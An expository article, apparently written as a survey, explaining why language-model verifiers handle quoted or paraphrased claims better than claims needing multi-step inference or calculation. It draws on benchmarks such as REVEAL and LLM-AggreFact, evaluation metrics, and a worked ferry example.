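# Why language models check direct quotations well but struggle with claims that must be inferred from retrieved evidence

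## What it means for a source to support a claim

Claim verification is the task of deciding whether a text supports a statement. Language models now often check summaries against articles, answers against web pages, and citations against scientific papers. A model usually recognises support when the claim repeats the source's words. It makes more mistakes when checking the claim requires combining several facts, doing a calculation, or noticing that a needed fact is missing.

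*What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) starts from the premise that recent systems come close to human scores on the standard benchmarks (fixed collections of examples with known answers) but in practical use keep failing on claims that need several steps, arithmetic or evidence from more than one sentence. It illustrates this with one example, in which a document gives the boiling point of water as 212°F and the claim gives it as 100°C. MiniCheck-7B, a model trained to check claims against documents, answered that the document does not support the claim. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), written by the organisers of a fact-checking competition, describes a similar weakness in language models, which still have more trouble with numerical claims than with others. One of the lab's tasks deals only with quantities and dates.

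### Four claims about a ferry

Here is a short invented text to serve as evidence:

> The only ship on the Skarvik route is the *Ulla*. The *Ulla* has room for 40 cars. It makes six crossings a day.

It supports all four of these claims, but a checker has to do something different for each.

| Claim | Kind | What the checker must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "The *Ulla* has room for 40 cars." | Verbatim quotation | Find the same string of characters in the text |
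| 2. "Forty cars fit on board the *Ulla*." | Paraphrase | Find the one sentence with the same meaning |
| 3. "The ship on the Skarvik route has room for 40 cars." | Inference from two facts | Look up which ship serves the route, then how many cars that ship holds |
| 4. "The Skarvik route can carry 240 cars a day." | Inference from three facts, with a calculation | Look up the ship, its capacity and its daily crossings, then multiply 40 by 6 |

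Checking Claim 1 doesn't require a language model, because a few lines of code can check whether the text contains the string. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) considered such cases so trivial that they removed statements closely matching part of the document before testing any model.

String comparison fails on claim 2, even if approximate matches are allowed. The source fully supports claim 2, which shares only a few words with it, but does not support "The *Ulla* has room for 400 cars", which differs from it by a single character. Any similarity threshold loose enough to accept claim 2 would also accept the unsupported sentence. Checking claims 2, 3 and 4 requires a judgement of entailment, which means deciding whether the claim must be true if the evidence is true.

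A string search can find a claim's exact words in a source that does not support the claim. For example, it would find claim 1 inside "Nobody believes that the *Ulla* has room for 40 cars." *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs such a search on every quotation. The paper repeats a caveat from the designers of an earlier system that the search shows that a quotation is present, but not whether it means what someone claims. In GopherCite, the system described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), software made sure that each quotation was verbatim, and human raters decided whether it supported the answer.

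Claims 1 and 2 have surface grounding, which means a checker can match each claim to one passage with the same meaning in the same or similar words. Claims 3 and 4 have inferential grounding, which means the checker must join facts, calculate or draw a conclusion that is not in any passage. These two categories are close to the quoted, paraphrased and entailed levels in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024).

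Claim 3 takes two hops. A hop is one lookup in a chain where each lookup depends on the result of the one before. Here, the checker must identify the ship before looking up its capacity. Claim 4 uses three facts, but its longest chain is still two hops, because once the checker has the ship's name, it can look up the capacity and the number of crossings in either order. The number of facts and the number of hops therefore measure different kinds of difficulty. Claim 3 also shows how a checker can be right by accident. A method that counted shared words would accept the claim because nearly all of its words occur in the text, but it would also accept the claim if the first sentence named another ship and the text no longer supported it.

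### How much a reader may add

*InteGround* (Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) defines entailment strictly and gives the textbook example: "All men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man" together entail "Socrates is mortal", because if the first two are true, the third must be true. Benchmark labellers often use a looser definition. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini launched a shared test of entailment, described in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005). They based it on what people would typically infer from a text, and counted very probable inferences as well as certain ones. One of their texts mentions a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal. They labelled the claim that he died in 1993 as entailed, although he could in theory have died of his wounds a year later.

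Nearly every such judgement also draws on knowledge from outside the text. For claim 4, the reader has to multiply and take "it" to mean the *Ulla*. Under the guidelines of TAC (2011), a later round of the same test at the Text Analysis Conference, the text together with background knowledge may entail a claim, but the knowledge alone may not. This rule is hard to apply to the boiling-point example. Converting Fahrenheit to Celsius takes outside knowledge, which is allowed. But a model could reach the same verdict while ignoring the document, simply because its training data contains many statements that water boils at 100°C.

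Parametric knowledge is what a model retains from training, as opposed to what it reads in the evidence. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) reports that models can settle many claims without evidence. When Pavlíček and colleagues removed the relevant evidence and left only passages written for other claims, their systems still reached a decision on 7% to 14% of the claims. The researchers do not treat these decisions as clear errors, since models can be right from memory.

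Human labellers also struggle to decide whether a source supports a claim. In a collection of 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, Seo and colleagues found 117 with a wrong label and another 159 that were ambiguous. About a fifth of the ambiguous examples depended on knowledge absent from the document, such as the fact that H₂O is water. Some of the errors a benchmark counts against a verifier are therefore due to wrong or ambiguous labels.

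A supported claim can still be false. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) propose testing support by asking whether a reader would agree with the statement "According to [the source], [the claim]." This doesn't test whether the source is right. When someone asked GopherCite what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted the advertising slogan. Menick and colleagues list that answer as supported but false. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers, raters judged 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative.

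A claim that someone said something is different from a claim that it is true. Suppose the evidence were "The harbour master said that the *Ulla* has room for 40 cars." This supports a claim about what the harbour master said, but it supports a claim about the ship only if the reader trusts the harbour master. The original ferry text supports the claim about the ship but doesn't mention a harbour master.

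Researchers have not always distinguished a claim from a report that someone made it. The organisers of TAC left phrases such as "the Norwegian Embassy said" out of some of the claims they took from news summaries. But the distinction can determine whether a source supports a claim. *MiniCheck* (2024), the paper that introduced the model in the boiling-point example, discusses a transcript in which one speaker predicts that airlines will blame weather and labour problems. A second speaker accepts the excuse about weather but rejects the one about labour. A summary saying that experts disagree about both excuses attributes an opinion to the second speaker that is not in the transcript.

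Checking a reported quotation is a separate task from checking whether its content is true. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) gives fact-checking models written guides to expert methods, and one guide deals only with whether a quotation is authentic, whether someone has cut or spliced it, and where to find the original transcript. Models also confuse whether someone holds a belief with whether the belief is true. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (2026), ten models had to confirm that a user held a stated belief. They were less accurate on average when the belief was false. Telling them not to fact-check the belief raised their accuracy.

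### Judging, finding and writing

The task in the ferry example is to judge whether the given evidence supports a given claim. A model that does this is called a verifier. Some verifiers are natural language inference (NLI) models, trained to label sentence pairs as entailed, contradicted or neither. Others are general language models given written instructions. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), for example, prompts the model to use only the supplied evidence, to pay attention to numbers, units and qualifiers, and to answer "Support", "Contradict" or "Not Enough Evidence". Many benchmarks merge the last two answers into one, "unsupported".

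Finding evidence is a separate task from judging it, and it can fail before a verifier starts. The TAC organisers used a search engine to pick up to 100 candidate sentences for each claim, and estimated that this missed about 20% of the sentences that entailed a claim. A verifier that answers "unsupported" may therefore have judged its evidence correctly but never received the sentence that supports the claim. In an earlier comparison by Pavlíček and colleagues, a system could search while it judged, so they could not tell whether its errors came from poor reading or poor searching. In their November 2026 study, every system reads the same fixed packet of passages for each claim.

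A third task is writing a claim together with its evidence, where the model writes a sentence and picks a quotation to support it. GopherCite did this in 2022, as did the medical question-answering models that Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026). A model can fail at this task by quoting too little, even if it would have noticed the same gap in someone else's work. Zhang and colleagues check the wording of quotations with code, but they use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output, to decide whether the quotations support the claims. Because the judge is acting as a verifier, an experiment that relies on one also has the weaknesses of verifiers, so it matters that these researchers compared their judges with human judgements.

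### Two ways to be wrong, and how to count them

A verifier can accept an unsupported claim or reject a supported one. Rao and Callison-Burch found both errors in their own small verifier. It accepted a claim about a football manager's complaint that the article did not support, because the phrases matched. It rejected a supported claim about the 1,000 Genomes project because the document did not mention the number of genomes. According to *DeepSciVerify* (2026), some models default to "not enough information" while others give a verdict on incomplete evidence. This difference matters when testing inference, because a verifier that accepted every claim would get a perfect score on a test that contained only supported claims.

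Plain accuracy has the same flaw when most claims are of one kind, which is usually the case in practice because most statements that language models generate are correct. For example, a set of 100 claims might contain 90 that are supported and 10 that are unsupported. Verifier A accepts all 100, while verifier B accepts 72 of the supported claims and rejects 8 of the unsupported ones.

| | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 |
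|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier A | 90% | 50% | 47% |
| Verifier B | 80% | 80% | 66% |

A has higher plain accuracy than B, even though it catches none of the unsupported claims. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on supported claims and the accuracy on unsupported ones. For A that is (100 + 0) / 2 = 50%, the same as tossing a coin, and for B it is (80 + 80) / 2 = 80%.

Macro-F1 is calculated from precision and recall. For each class, precision is the share of the claims a verifier puts in that class that belong there, and recall is the share of the claims belonging to that class that it finds. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two classes' F1 scores. B rejects 26 claims, only 8 of them rightly, so on unsupported claims its precision is 31%, its recall 80% and its F1 44%. On supported claims its F1 is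 88%. B's 18 wrong rejections lower its macro-F1 more than its balanced accuracy. Neither score shows whether a verifier is too quick to accept claims or too quick to reject them. For example, a verifier that is right on 95% of supported claims and 55% of unsupported claims has the same balanced accuracy as one with those two figures swapped.

Seo and colleagues compared MiniCheck-7B, a small verifier, with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model that had nine worked examples in its prompt. Both models had lower macro-F1 scores on the harder datasets, and MiniCheck-7B's scores fell further. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, MiniCheck-7B scored 89.8 and o1 scored 93.2. Their scores were 74.9 and 85.3 on Hover, which contains multi-hop claims that require linking several pieces of evidence, and 59.3 and 75.1 on CoverBench, a collection of complex claims. The small model may have done worse partly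 because it had too little training on such claims. When the researchers added 25,200 synthetic multi-hop examples to the training of another small verifier, its score rose from 75.6 to 81.0 on Hover and from 58.5 to 66.0 on CoverBench. But CoverBench also includes financial tables and structured data, so low scores there could reflect the format of the evidence as well as the difficulty of the inference.

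## Reasoning steps checked one at a time: the REVEAL test

A verifier that rejects the fourth ferry claim may have missed one of the three facts, or found all three and multiplied wrongly. A single verdict on the whole claim doesn't distinguish these errors. Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) separated them in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* by building REVEAL, a collection of model-written reasoning in which people labelled each step as a fact to check against a source, a conclusion to check against the earlier steps, or both.

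The reasoning consists of chains of thought, the steps a model writes out before its answer. Judging only the answer would miss many errors, because a chain can contain a faulty step and still end correctly. In *GRACE*, a more recent test of the same kind, 49.5% of the chains with at least one faulty step reached the right answer (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026).

### How the labelling worked

The main part of REVEAL has 704 questions from four existing collections. Some need everyday knowledge or knowledge of sport, some need two lookups in Wikipedia, and some call for an estimate, such as how much water a school uses in a week. GPT-3 and two Google models wrote 1,002 answers to them, with 3,360 steps in total. Annotators made up to four decisions about each step:

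1. They decided whether the step helps to answer the question. Nearly all steps did (98.6%).
2. They classed it as an attribution step, which states a fact to be checked against a source, a logic step, which draws a conclusion from earlier steps, or both.
3. For an attribution step, they read up to three Wikipedia paragraphs and judged whether each one fully supported the step, partly supported it, contradicted it or did none of these. They stopped once a paragraph fully supported or contradicted the step.
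4. For a logic step, they judged whether it followed from the question and the earlier steps, taking every stated fact as true.

The fourth rule matters in an example about whether California or Texas has more people. The chain gives Texas 39.53 million people and California 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more. The error is in the first step, which gives the wrong figure for Texas, but the conclusion counts as logically correct because 39.53 is more than 39.24. An example from the project's pilot phase correctly states that a black widow is a spider and that peaches are a fruit, but its conclusion, that a black widow would have use for peaches, doesn't follow from those facts. Written out this way, the fourth ferry claim would become three attribution steps and one logic step, the multiplication.

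The researchers split the annotation of support and logic into two tasks, usually with five annotators on each. They reasoned that reading a paragraph closely and looking for gaps in an argument are different kinds of work, and that doing both at once makes each harder.

### Scores for facts and for logic

Jacovi and colleagues then tested five verifiers on the steps. In the attribution test, a verifier received one Wikipedia paragraph and one step, and decided whether the paragraph fully supported the step. In the logic test, it received the earlier steps instead of a paragraph. Four verifiers were general language models with up to eight worked examples in their prompts. The fifth was an 11-billion-parameter NLI model based on T5.

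| Verifier | Attribution (macro-F1) | Logic (macro-F1) | F1 on correct logic steps | F1 on incorrect logic steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-UL2-20B | 65.2 | 59.4 | 85.1 | 33.8 |
| Flan-PaLM-540B | 85.1 | 68.6 | 90.2 | 47.1 |
| PaLM-2-L | 85.9 | 77.6 | 90.3 | 64.9 |
| GPT-3 | 81.4 | 59.4 | 86.7 | 32.2 |
| T5 NLI model | 88.4 | 47.3 | 57.6 | 37.1 |

All five verifiers scored lower on logic than on attribution. The NLI model scored highest on attribution but lowest on logic, where it did little better than the score of about 44 that a verifier would get by calling every step correct.

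The prompted models were biased towards answering "correct". GPT-3, for example, had an F1 of 86.7 on correct steps and 32.2 on incorrect ones. The paper's text puts all the prompted models at roughly 33% to 47% on incorrect steps, but its detailed results give PaLM-2-L, the best model, 64.9, so that model was less biased than the text suggests. The NLI model had the opposite bias and rejected many correct steps. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a 2025 survey, cites these results as a sign that off-the-shelf NLI models may be unsuitable for judging whether a step follows, although several earlier metrics use them for that.

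The models that wrote the chains had the opposite weakness. In 77.3% of the chains, at least one step lacked full support, while only 18.5% contained a logical error. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that models struggle more with attribution when writing chains of thought and more with logic when checking them. The evidence about writing is weaker, because the models answered from memory and the researchers looked for Wikipedia paragraphs only afterwards. Some steps therefore lack support because the search failed. Of 40 unsupported steps the researchers examined, 19 were factually wrong.

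Checking steps separately also gave better verdicts on whole chains. PaLM-2-L scored 61.9 when it judged in one go whether a chain was fully correct, and 76.4 when the researchers combined its verdicts on the individual steps. GPT-3's score rose from 35.6 to 71.9. *SAFE* (2026) uses the same division into attribution and logic steps to check a model while it is still reasoning.

### Other explanations for the difference

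The two tests have different mixes of labels, which could distort the comparison. About 80% of the logic steps were correct, but only 24% of the pairs of step and paragraph showed full support. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of the items it should accept and half of those it should reject. Its macro-F1 would be 60 on the attribution mix and 75 on the logic mix. If the prompted models had the same tendency to accept too much in both tests, they would therefore have scored higher on logic than on attribution. They scored lower on logic, so the mix of labels doesn't explain their results.

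The different mixes of good and bad items may explain part of the NLI model's 41-point drop. A verifier that accepts half of the good items and 5% of the bad ones would score 75 on the attribution mix and 57 on the logic mix, a drop of only 18 points.

The attribution and logic tests also differ in their inputs. The NLI model was trained on premises paired with claims, including claims paired with Wikipedia evidence, which are much more like the attribution test than like a list of reasoning steps. The verifiers may also not have seen the question in the logic test. Annotators judged each logic step against the question and the earlier steps, but the published prompt template contains only the earlier steps. A final step such as "So the answer is Texas" is hard to judge without the question.

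Attribution in REVEAL is also close to surface grounding, partly because of how annotators applied the labels. Of the 40 unsupported steps the researchers examined, 13 were true and had a relevant paragraph, but confirming them took further reasoning or outside knowledge. For instance, one paragraph used "ACM" where the step had "Association for Computing Machinery", and the annotator marked the step unsupported. A verifier that required close wording would have given the same label.

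The labels are uncertain. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.49 for attribution and 0.46 for logic. The researchers set aside the 18% of chains that had at least one step on which fewer than three annotators agreed, and tested verifiers on the rest. This made the labels cleaner, but 42% of the disputed logic steps involved a calculation or a change of units, so the test now has fewer of the steps that the fourth ferry claim would need. It also has few logical errors, since annotators marked 1,063 of the 1,250 logic steps correct. That leaves at most 187 for measuring whether a verifier catches mistakes.

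Finally, all five verifiers are several generations old. In June 2026, Pham and colleagues tested newer models on reasoning chains whose writers could see the source text. Human annotators labelled 2,044 steps from two kinds of question. Grounding questions require linking facts from several Wikipedia passages, and inference questions come from logic exams. The table shows each model's F1, averaged over the two datasets for each kind of question.

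| Model | Grounding | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 79.3 | 83.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5 | 75.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 77.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71.8 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.2 | 40.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.2 | 37.3 |

The two columns differ in difficulty. The grounding texts have a median length of 1,562 words and the inference texts 128, and faulty steps are more common in the grounding chains. Many grounding steps also need inference because they join facts from different passages. But every model faced the same items, so the differences between models are still informative. The two smallest models scored 17 to 19 points lower on inference than on grounding, GPT-5.4 only 6 points lower, and Gemini-3.1-Pro 4 points higher. A large weakness in logic therefore seems to be specific to weaker verifiers, including those that Jacovi and colleagues had in 2024, rather than general to language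 models. However, the researchers picked test items on which three language models had disagreed, so the scores might differ on ordinary items.

### People and GPT-4 on the same texts

Low scores on inference could also mean that inference is hard for people too, and REVEAL has no human score to compare with its verifiers' scores. Sanyal, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 with crowd workers in *Are Machines Better at Complex Reasoning?*. They drew 100 claims from each of ten datasets and asked both whether a short text supported each claim. Three workers who had passed two qualifying rounds judged each claim, and the majority answer counted. GPT-4 averaged a macro-F1 of 75 and the workers 73.

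These averages combine large differences in both directions. GPT-4 led by 79 to 67 on ANLI and by 76 to 63 on CosmosQA, two datasets that often require several steps of reasoning. The workers led by 91 to 80 on Entailer, where most claims follow from combining about two science sentences, and by 74 to 61 on SocialIQA, which is about everyday social situations.

The researchers then sorted the claims from these four datasets by the kind of reasoning they needed. GPT-4 did clearly better than people on claims that took several steps. For example, checking the claim that *Joe* was a book before it was a film required noticing a 1991 novel mentioned near the end of a long sentence of film credits. People did slightly better on claims that took one simple step. When the text lacked a needed fact, GPT-4 and people did about equally well.

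This doesn't contradict REVEAL, which compares a model's score on logic with its score on attribution. GPT-4's scores on ANLI, CosmosQA and Entailer were all between 76 and 80, while the workers' scores ranged from 63 to 91. GPT-4 led on the harder texts mainly because people did much worse on them. Sanyal and colleagues suggest that people did worse because they can hold only about four items in short-term memory.

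The human lead on simple deductions may be partly an effect of the instructions. In one example that GPT-4 got wrong, the text states that iron oxide can be made from oxygen and rust, and that both are gases at room temperature. The claim, which the dataset labels as supported, is that iron oxide can be made from two elements that are gases at room temperature. Rust is not a gas, so a model that relied on its knowledge from training would reject the claim. The workers were told to assume that the text was correct, while GPT-4's prompt only asked whether the claim was correct given the text. The samples were also small. GPT-4 scored 86 on the full Entailer dataset, six points higher than on the 100 claims the workers saw.

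### Relations lost when a text is split

REVEAL keeps every conclusion as a step that a verifier must check. Many fact-checking systems instead split a text into atomic claims, each containing one piece of information, then check the claims separately and count how many are true. *LOREFACT* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an error this can miss: "Because Mars has a smaller mass than Earth, it rotates slower than Earth." Splitting the sentence produces two claims, that Mars has a smaller mass and that Mars rotates more slowly. Both are true, so the sentence gets a perfect score, even though a planet's mass doesn't determine how fast it rotates. The error is in the word "because", which neither claim includes.

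To measure how often this happens, the researchers had GPT-4o write 1,080 long answers on 36 topics. For each answer, GPT-4o produced ten true and ten false claims, joined some of them into statements with a deliberate error, and then wrote the answer around those statements. The error could be a false claim or a false connection between true ones. Annotators found 5,706 logical statements in the answers and labelled each as causal, conditional, temporal or concessive (using "although", for example), and as true or false. Two annotators agreed in 92% of cases, and a third settled the rest.

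Three existing fact-checkers that split texts into claims gave the answers average scores of 89 to 93 out of 100, but their lists of claims preserved only 1% to 3% of the logical relations. Xie and colleagues built a system that checks the atomic claims and also looks for a relation in each sentence. If it finds one, five language models read three search results and vote on whether the relation holds. The system detected 80.5% of the relations and gave the answers an average score of 59.

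The lower score doesn't prove better judgement. The system's verdicts were right for 73.7% of the statements whose relation type it had identified correctly. Because of how the researchers generated the texts, 4,429 of the 5,706 statements (77.6%) are false, so a system that answered "false" every time would probably have done slightly better. The tested system wrongly accepted that seasonal temperature differences would disappear completely if the Earth's axis had no tilt. The tilt does cause the seasons, but "completely" overstates its effect. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that splitting loses relations, but little evidence that language models can judge the relations a system keeps.

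The loss is smaller in real text. On 50 political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, the older systems preserved between 22% and 52% of the relations, and the new one detected 94%. All these systems check claims against web searches, so they test whether a relation is true, not whether a particular source supports it.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, found a similar loss when checking summaries against a given source. They took summaries of books and television episodes and had a model retell the same events in a different order, so that each event was accurate but the story suggested false causes. In their example, a man's violence comes before a break-up, but the reordered version makes it look like a reaction to the woman going out with someone else. They scored checkers by how often they rated a faithful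 summary above a misleading one, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o-mini scored 50.5% when it checked atomic facts one by one, which ignores the order of events. It scored 64.2% when it compared the whole summary with the source, so it still missed many of the false stories.

Some newer systems split the text but keep a record of how the parts are related. *TRUST Agents* (2026) has a language model return the atomic claims, a logical formula that connects them, and a list of any causal links. For the claim that a policy reduced unemployment and increased wages in 2024, the formula makes the whole claim true only if every part is true. The causal links are still necessary because unemployment could have fallen that year for reasons unrelated to the policy.

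## What the standard benchmarks ask for: 24,000 verification examples classified

Researchers compare many verifiers on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of labelled examples that *MiniCheck* introduced in 2024 alongside the verifier of the same name. The collection includes REVEAL's labels for attribution but not its labels for logic, where verifiers did worse. Rao and Callison-Burch studied what kinds of reasoning the whole collection requires and concluded that it mostly rewards finding a passage that matches the claim. That would explain how a verifier can score well on LLM-AggreFact and still fail on claims that need inference.

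### LLM-AggreFact and MiniCheck

Each example has a document, a claim and a human label. Nearly all the claims are sentences that language models wrote while summarising a text or answering a question. *MiniCheck* excluded datasets with deliberately planted errors, because such errors look unnatural. Claims that annotators marked as partly supported count as unsupported. The table describes the ten original datasets' development examples, which are separate from the final test.

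| Dataset | Claims | Examples | Words per claim | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | News summaries | 459 | 56 | 13% |
| AggreFact-XSum | Very short news summaries | 777 | 26 | 49% |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | Summaries of interviews | 1,800 | 21 | 20% |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | Summaries of council meetings | 1,607 | 22 | 18% |
| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences with citations | 349 | 27 | 67% |
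| REVEAL | Attribution steps | 1,656 | 11 | 77% |
| ClaimVerify | Answers from AI search engines | 1,093 | 21 | 25% |
| FactCheck-GPT | Atomic claims from model answers | 1,537 | 14 | 83% |
| ExpertQA | Answers to experts' questions | 3,773 | 29 | 22% |
| LFQA | Long answers to everyday questions | 2,029 | 25 | 43% |

The benchmark's organisers later added an eleventh dataset, *RAGTruth*, as LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* explains. RAGTruth contains nearly 18,000 answers by models that had retrieved text to work from. Rao and Callison-Burch count nine datasets, probably because they group closely related ones together.

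A verifier's score is the average of its balanced accuracy on each dataset, so the 349 WiCE examples together count as much as the 3,773 from ExpertQA. In the original comparison, GPT-4 scored 75.3. The best MiniCheck model, which has 770 million parameters, scored 74.7 at less than 1/400 of the cost.

MiniCheck argues that earlier verifiers often overlooked some of the facts in a claim and struggled to reason across sentences, so its training data was designed to teach models to check every fact and combine information from different sentences. GPT-3.5 split each claim into facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support it only in combination, then put all the sentences into a document. For example, the claim that a stadium in Tijuana holds 3,000 people is supported by combining its former capacity of 1,500 with the fact that renovations have doubled it. Leaving out one sentence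 of a pair produced a document that no longer supported the claim. For a second set of training examples, sentences were removed one at a time from real news articles, and GPT-4 checked whether the remaining text still supported a summary.

Trained without this data, on only an older NLI dataset, the model scored 59.9 instead of 74.7. Part of the drop came from a badly placed cut-off between "supported" and "unsupported". With the cut-off tuned for each dataset, the model scored 75.1 with the data and 69.1 without it. The remaining six-point gap suggests that some examples in LLM-AggreFact require a verifier to combine sentences, although the extra training may have helped in other ways too. *MiniCheck* lists as a limitation that the benchmark doesn't require verifiers to combine evidence from different documents or from widely separated parts of one document.

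### Six ways to justify a verdict

Rao and Callison-Burch had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write a step-by-step justification followed by a yes-or-no verdict for each of 30,400 development examples. They kept the 24,100 reasoning traces whose verdict agreed with the human label. They then sampled 1,000 of these from across the datasets and sorted them by the main way each one justified its verdict, which gave six patterns.

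| Pattern | Example claim | Justification in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Direct matching | Proper clean-up is essential before inserting a vaginoscope | The document contains the same sentence |
| Nuance and implication | Reviewers praise a restaurant's fresh, high-quality ingredients | One reviewer describes shrimp "you could really sink your teeth into" |
| Absence of evidence | A star's mass and energy determine its temperature | The document explains how to estimate the temperature from the star's spectrum, but doesn't mention mass or energy as a cause |
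| Synthesis | Customers find a restaurant's food poor | One review calls the food "horrible" and another complains about the broth |
| Mismatch of scope | Thermodynamics provides the laws of energy conservation, mass conservation and chemical equilibrium | The document covers only energy conservation |
| Step-by-step checking | A recipe says to return the beef and its juices to the pan with tomato sauce, liver spread and bay leaves | One passage contains every part of the instruction |

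Direct matching, which includes both quotations and paraphrases, was by far the most common pattern, and paraphrases are probably the larger group. When Seo and colleagues sampled 100 examples from each of the eleven datasets, a language model judged 566 of the claims clear enough to check on their own. Only 40 of those closely copied the document's wording, and 26 of the 40 came from REVEAL. So the benchmark seldom tests whether a verifier can spot a verbatim quotation. Most of the matching it tests involves recognizing a paraphrase, as in the second ferry claim, "Forty cars fit on board the *Ulla*."

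The patterns are less informative about inference. "Step-by-step checking" means checking a procedure or sequence, not a chain of lookups that depend on each other, and the recipe trace only matches a list of ingredients to one passage. The third and fourth ferry claims would both count as synthesis, but so would the restaurant reviews, where no lookup depends on an earlier one. None of the six patterns covers calculation.

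A separate test suggests that LLM-AggreFact requires little arithmetic. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) turned school mathematics problems into pairs of claims, one with the right answer and one with a plausible wrong answer. MiniCheck-7B, Bespoke Labs' larger version of MiniCheck, was right on 51.3% of them, where guessing would give 50%. Its average on LLM-AggreFact is 77.4, so a verifier can do well there with almost no ability to calculate.

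The datasets differ widely. Synthesis appears in about half of the AggreFact-CNN traces, while step-by-step checking is rare everywhere, with a maximum of 0.9% in RAGTruth. Absence of evidence ranges from under 1% in AggreFact-CNN to over 70% in FactCheck-GPT, partly because only 13% of the claims in AggreFact-CNN are labeled unsupported, compared with 83% in FactCheck-GPT.

The high rate of synthesis in AggreFact-CNN may also simply reflect the length of its claims, which are whole summaries averaging 3.2 sentences (Godbole and Jia, 2025, *Verify with Caution*). Even if each sentence of a summary matches a single passage, the trace has to refer to several parts of the article. The difference between using several passages and drawing a conclusion from them together may reconcile Rao and Callison-Burch's finding with a remark in *MiniCheck* that most examples in the benchmark require reasoning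 across several sentences. A typical claim contains two to four facts, and a verifier may only have to find each one in a different sentence.

### How far the count can be trusted

Rao and Callison-Burch report 27,988 instances of direct matching, more than the 24,100 traces they kept. Either some traces count more than once or the figure includes discarded examples. They don't explain how they extended the classification from the 1,000 traces they read to the rest. Almost any justification quotes or paraphrases the document at some point, even one that goes on to combine several facts, so the figure can't show what share of the examples need only matching.

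Discarding the 6,300 traces that disagreed with the labels may have removed many of the harder examples. Those traces were 21% of the total, so leaving them out could make a pattern look much rarer than it is. If synthesis accounted for 5% of the kept traces and every discarded one also needed it, its true share would be 25%.

The pooled count also depends heavily on RAGTruth, which must supply about half of the 30,400, since the ten original datasets have 15,080 development examples between them. AggreFact-CNN supplies only 1.5%, but it determines 9% of a verifier's score because the benchmark weights all eleven datasets equally. Synthesis therefore has a larger share of the score than of the traces.

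The traces also show only how GPT-4o-mini justified its verdicts, which may differ from what the examples require or even from how the model reached those verdicts. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, found signs that the same model sometimes relies on memory when checking a summary. They gave it Wikipedia articles altered to include false statements, each with one summary that repeated the false statement and one that gave the true fact. The model should have preferred the first, but it gave a higher score to the summary that contradicted the article in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the article was accurate. Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that another model might have produced different traces and that sorting them involved subjective judgement.

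### Word overlap as a shortcut

Godbole and Jia tested the role of matching without using traces. They ran five verifiers on LLM-AggreFact, including MiniCheck-7B and GPT-4-turbo, and measured how many of each claim's pairs of neighbouring words also occur in the document. Among summaries and long answers with high overlap, the verifiers caught only about half of the unsupported claims. When overlap was low, they more often rejected supported claims. Both errors would be expected if the verifiers rely partly on shared words. However, an unsupported claim with high overlap often contains one small mistake in otherwise copied text, which is hard for any reader to notice.

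In a second experiment, MiniCheck-7B read long documents in pieces of about 500 words. Some claims shared words with several parts of a document, so no single piece contained all the overlap. On 8 of 11 datasets, splitting the document changed the verdict on more than 10% of these claims from "supported" to "unsupported". Changes in the other direction stayed below 5%. At least some of the benchmark's claims therefore seem to draw on passages that are far apart, even though the benchmark wasn't designed to test for this.

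Ramprasad and Wallace trained a small classifier to predict human labels from surface features such as word overlap. They called an example easy if the classifier was confidently right and hard if it was confidently wrong, then tested six verifiers on both groups, using examples from LLM-AggreFact and several other collections. All six did worse on the hard examples, though MiniCheck and GPT-4o-mini held up better than most of the older methods. This suggests that the verifiers lose accuracy when surface features point to the wrong label. The comparison may exaggerate the effect, because a supported claim that someone wrongly labelled as unsupported could also end up in the hard group.

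### The boiling-point example

In the earlier boiling-point example, MiniCheck-7B should have accepted the claim, because 100°C equals 212°F (100 × 9/5 + 32 = 212). A verifier with only 1 billion parameters, trained to write out its reasoning before its verdict, did accept it.

In the successful trace, the model first wrongly gives 100C as "equivalent to 100F". It then converts the temperature again, gets 212F and accepts the claim without correcting the first conversion. Under REVEAL's step-by-step checking, this would be a faulty chain with a correct answer.

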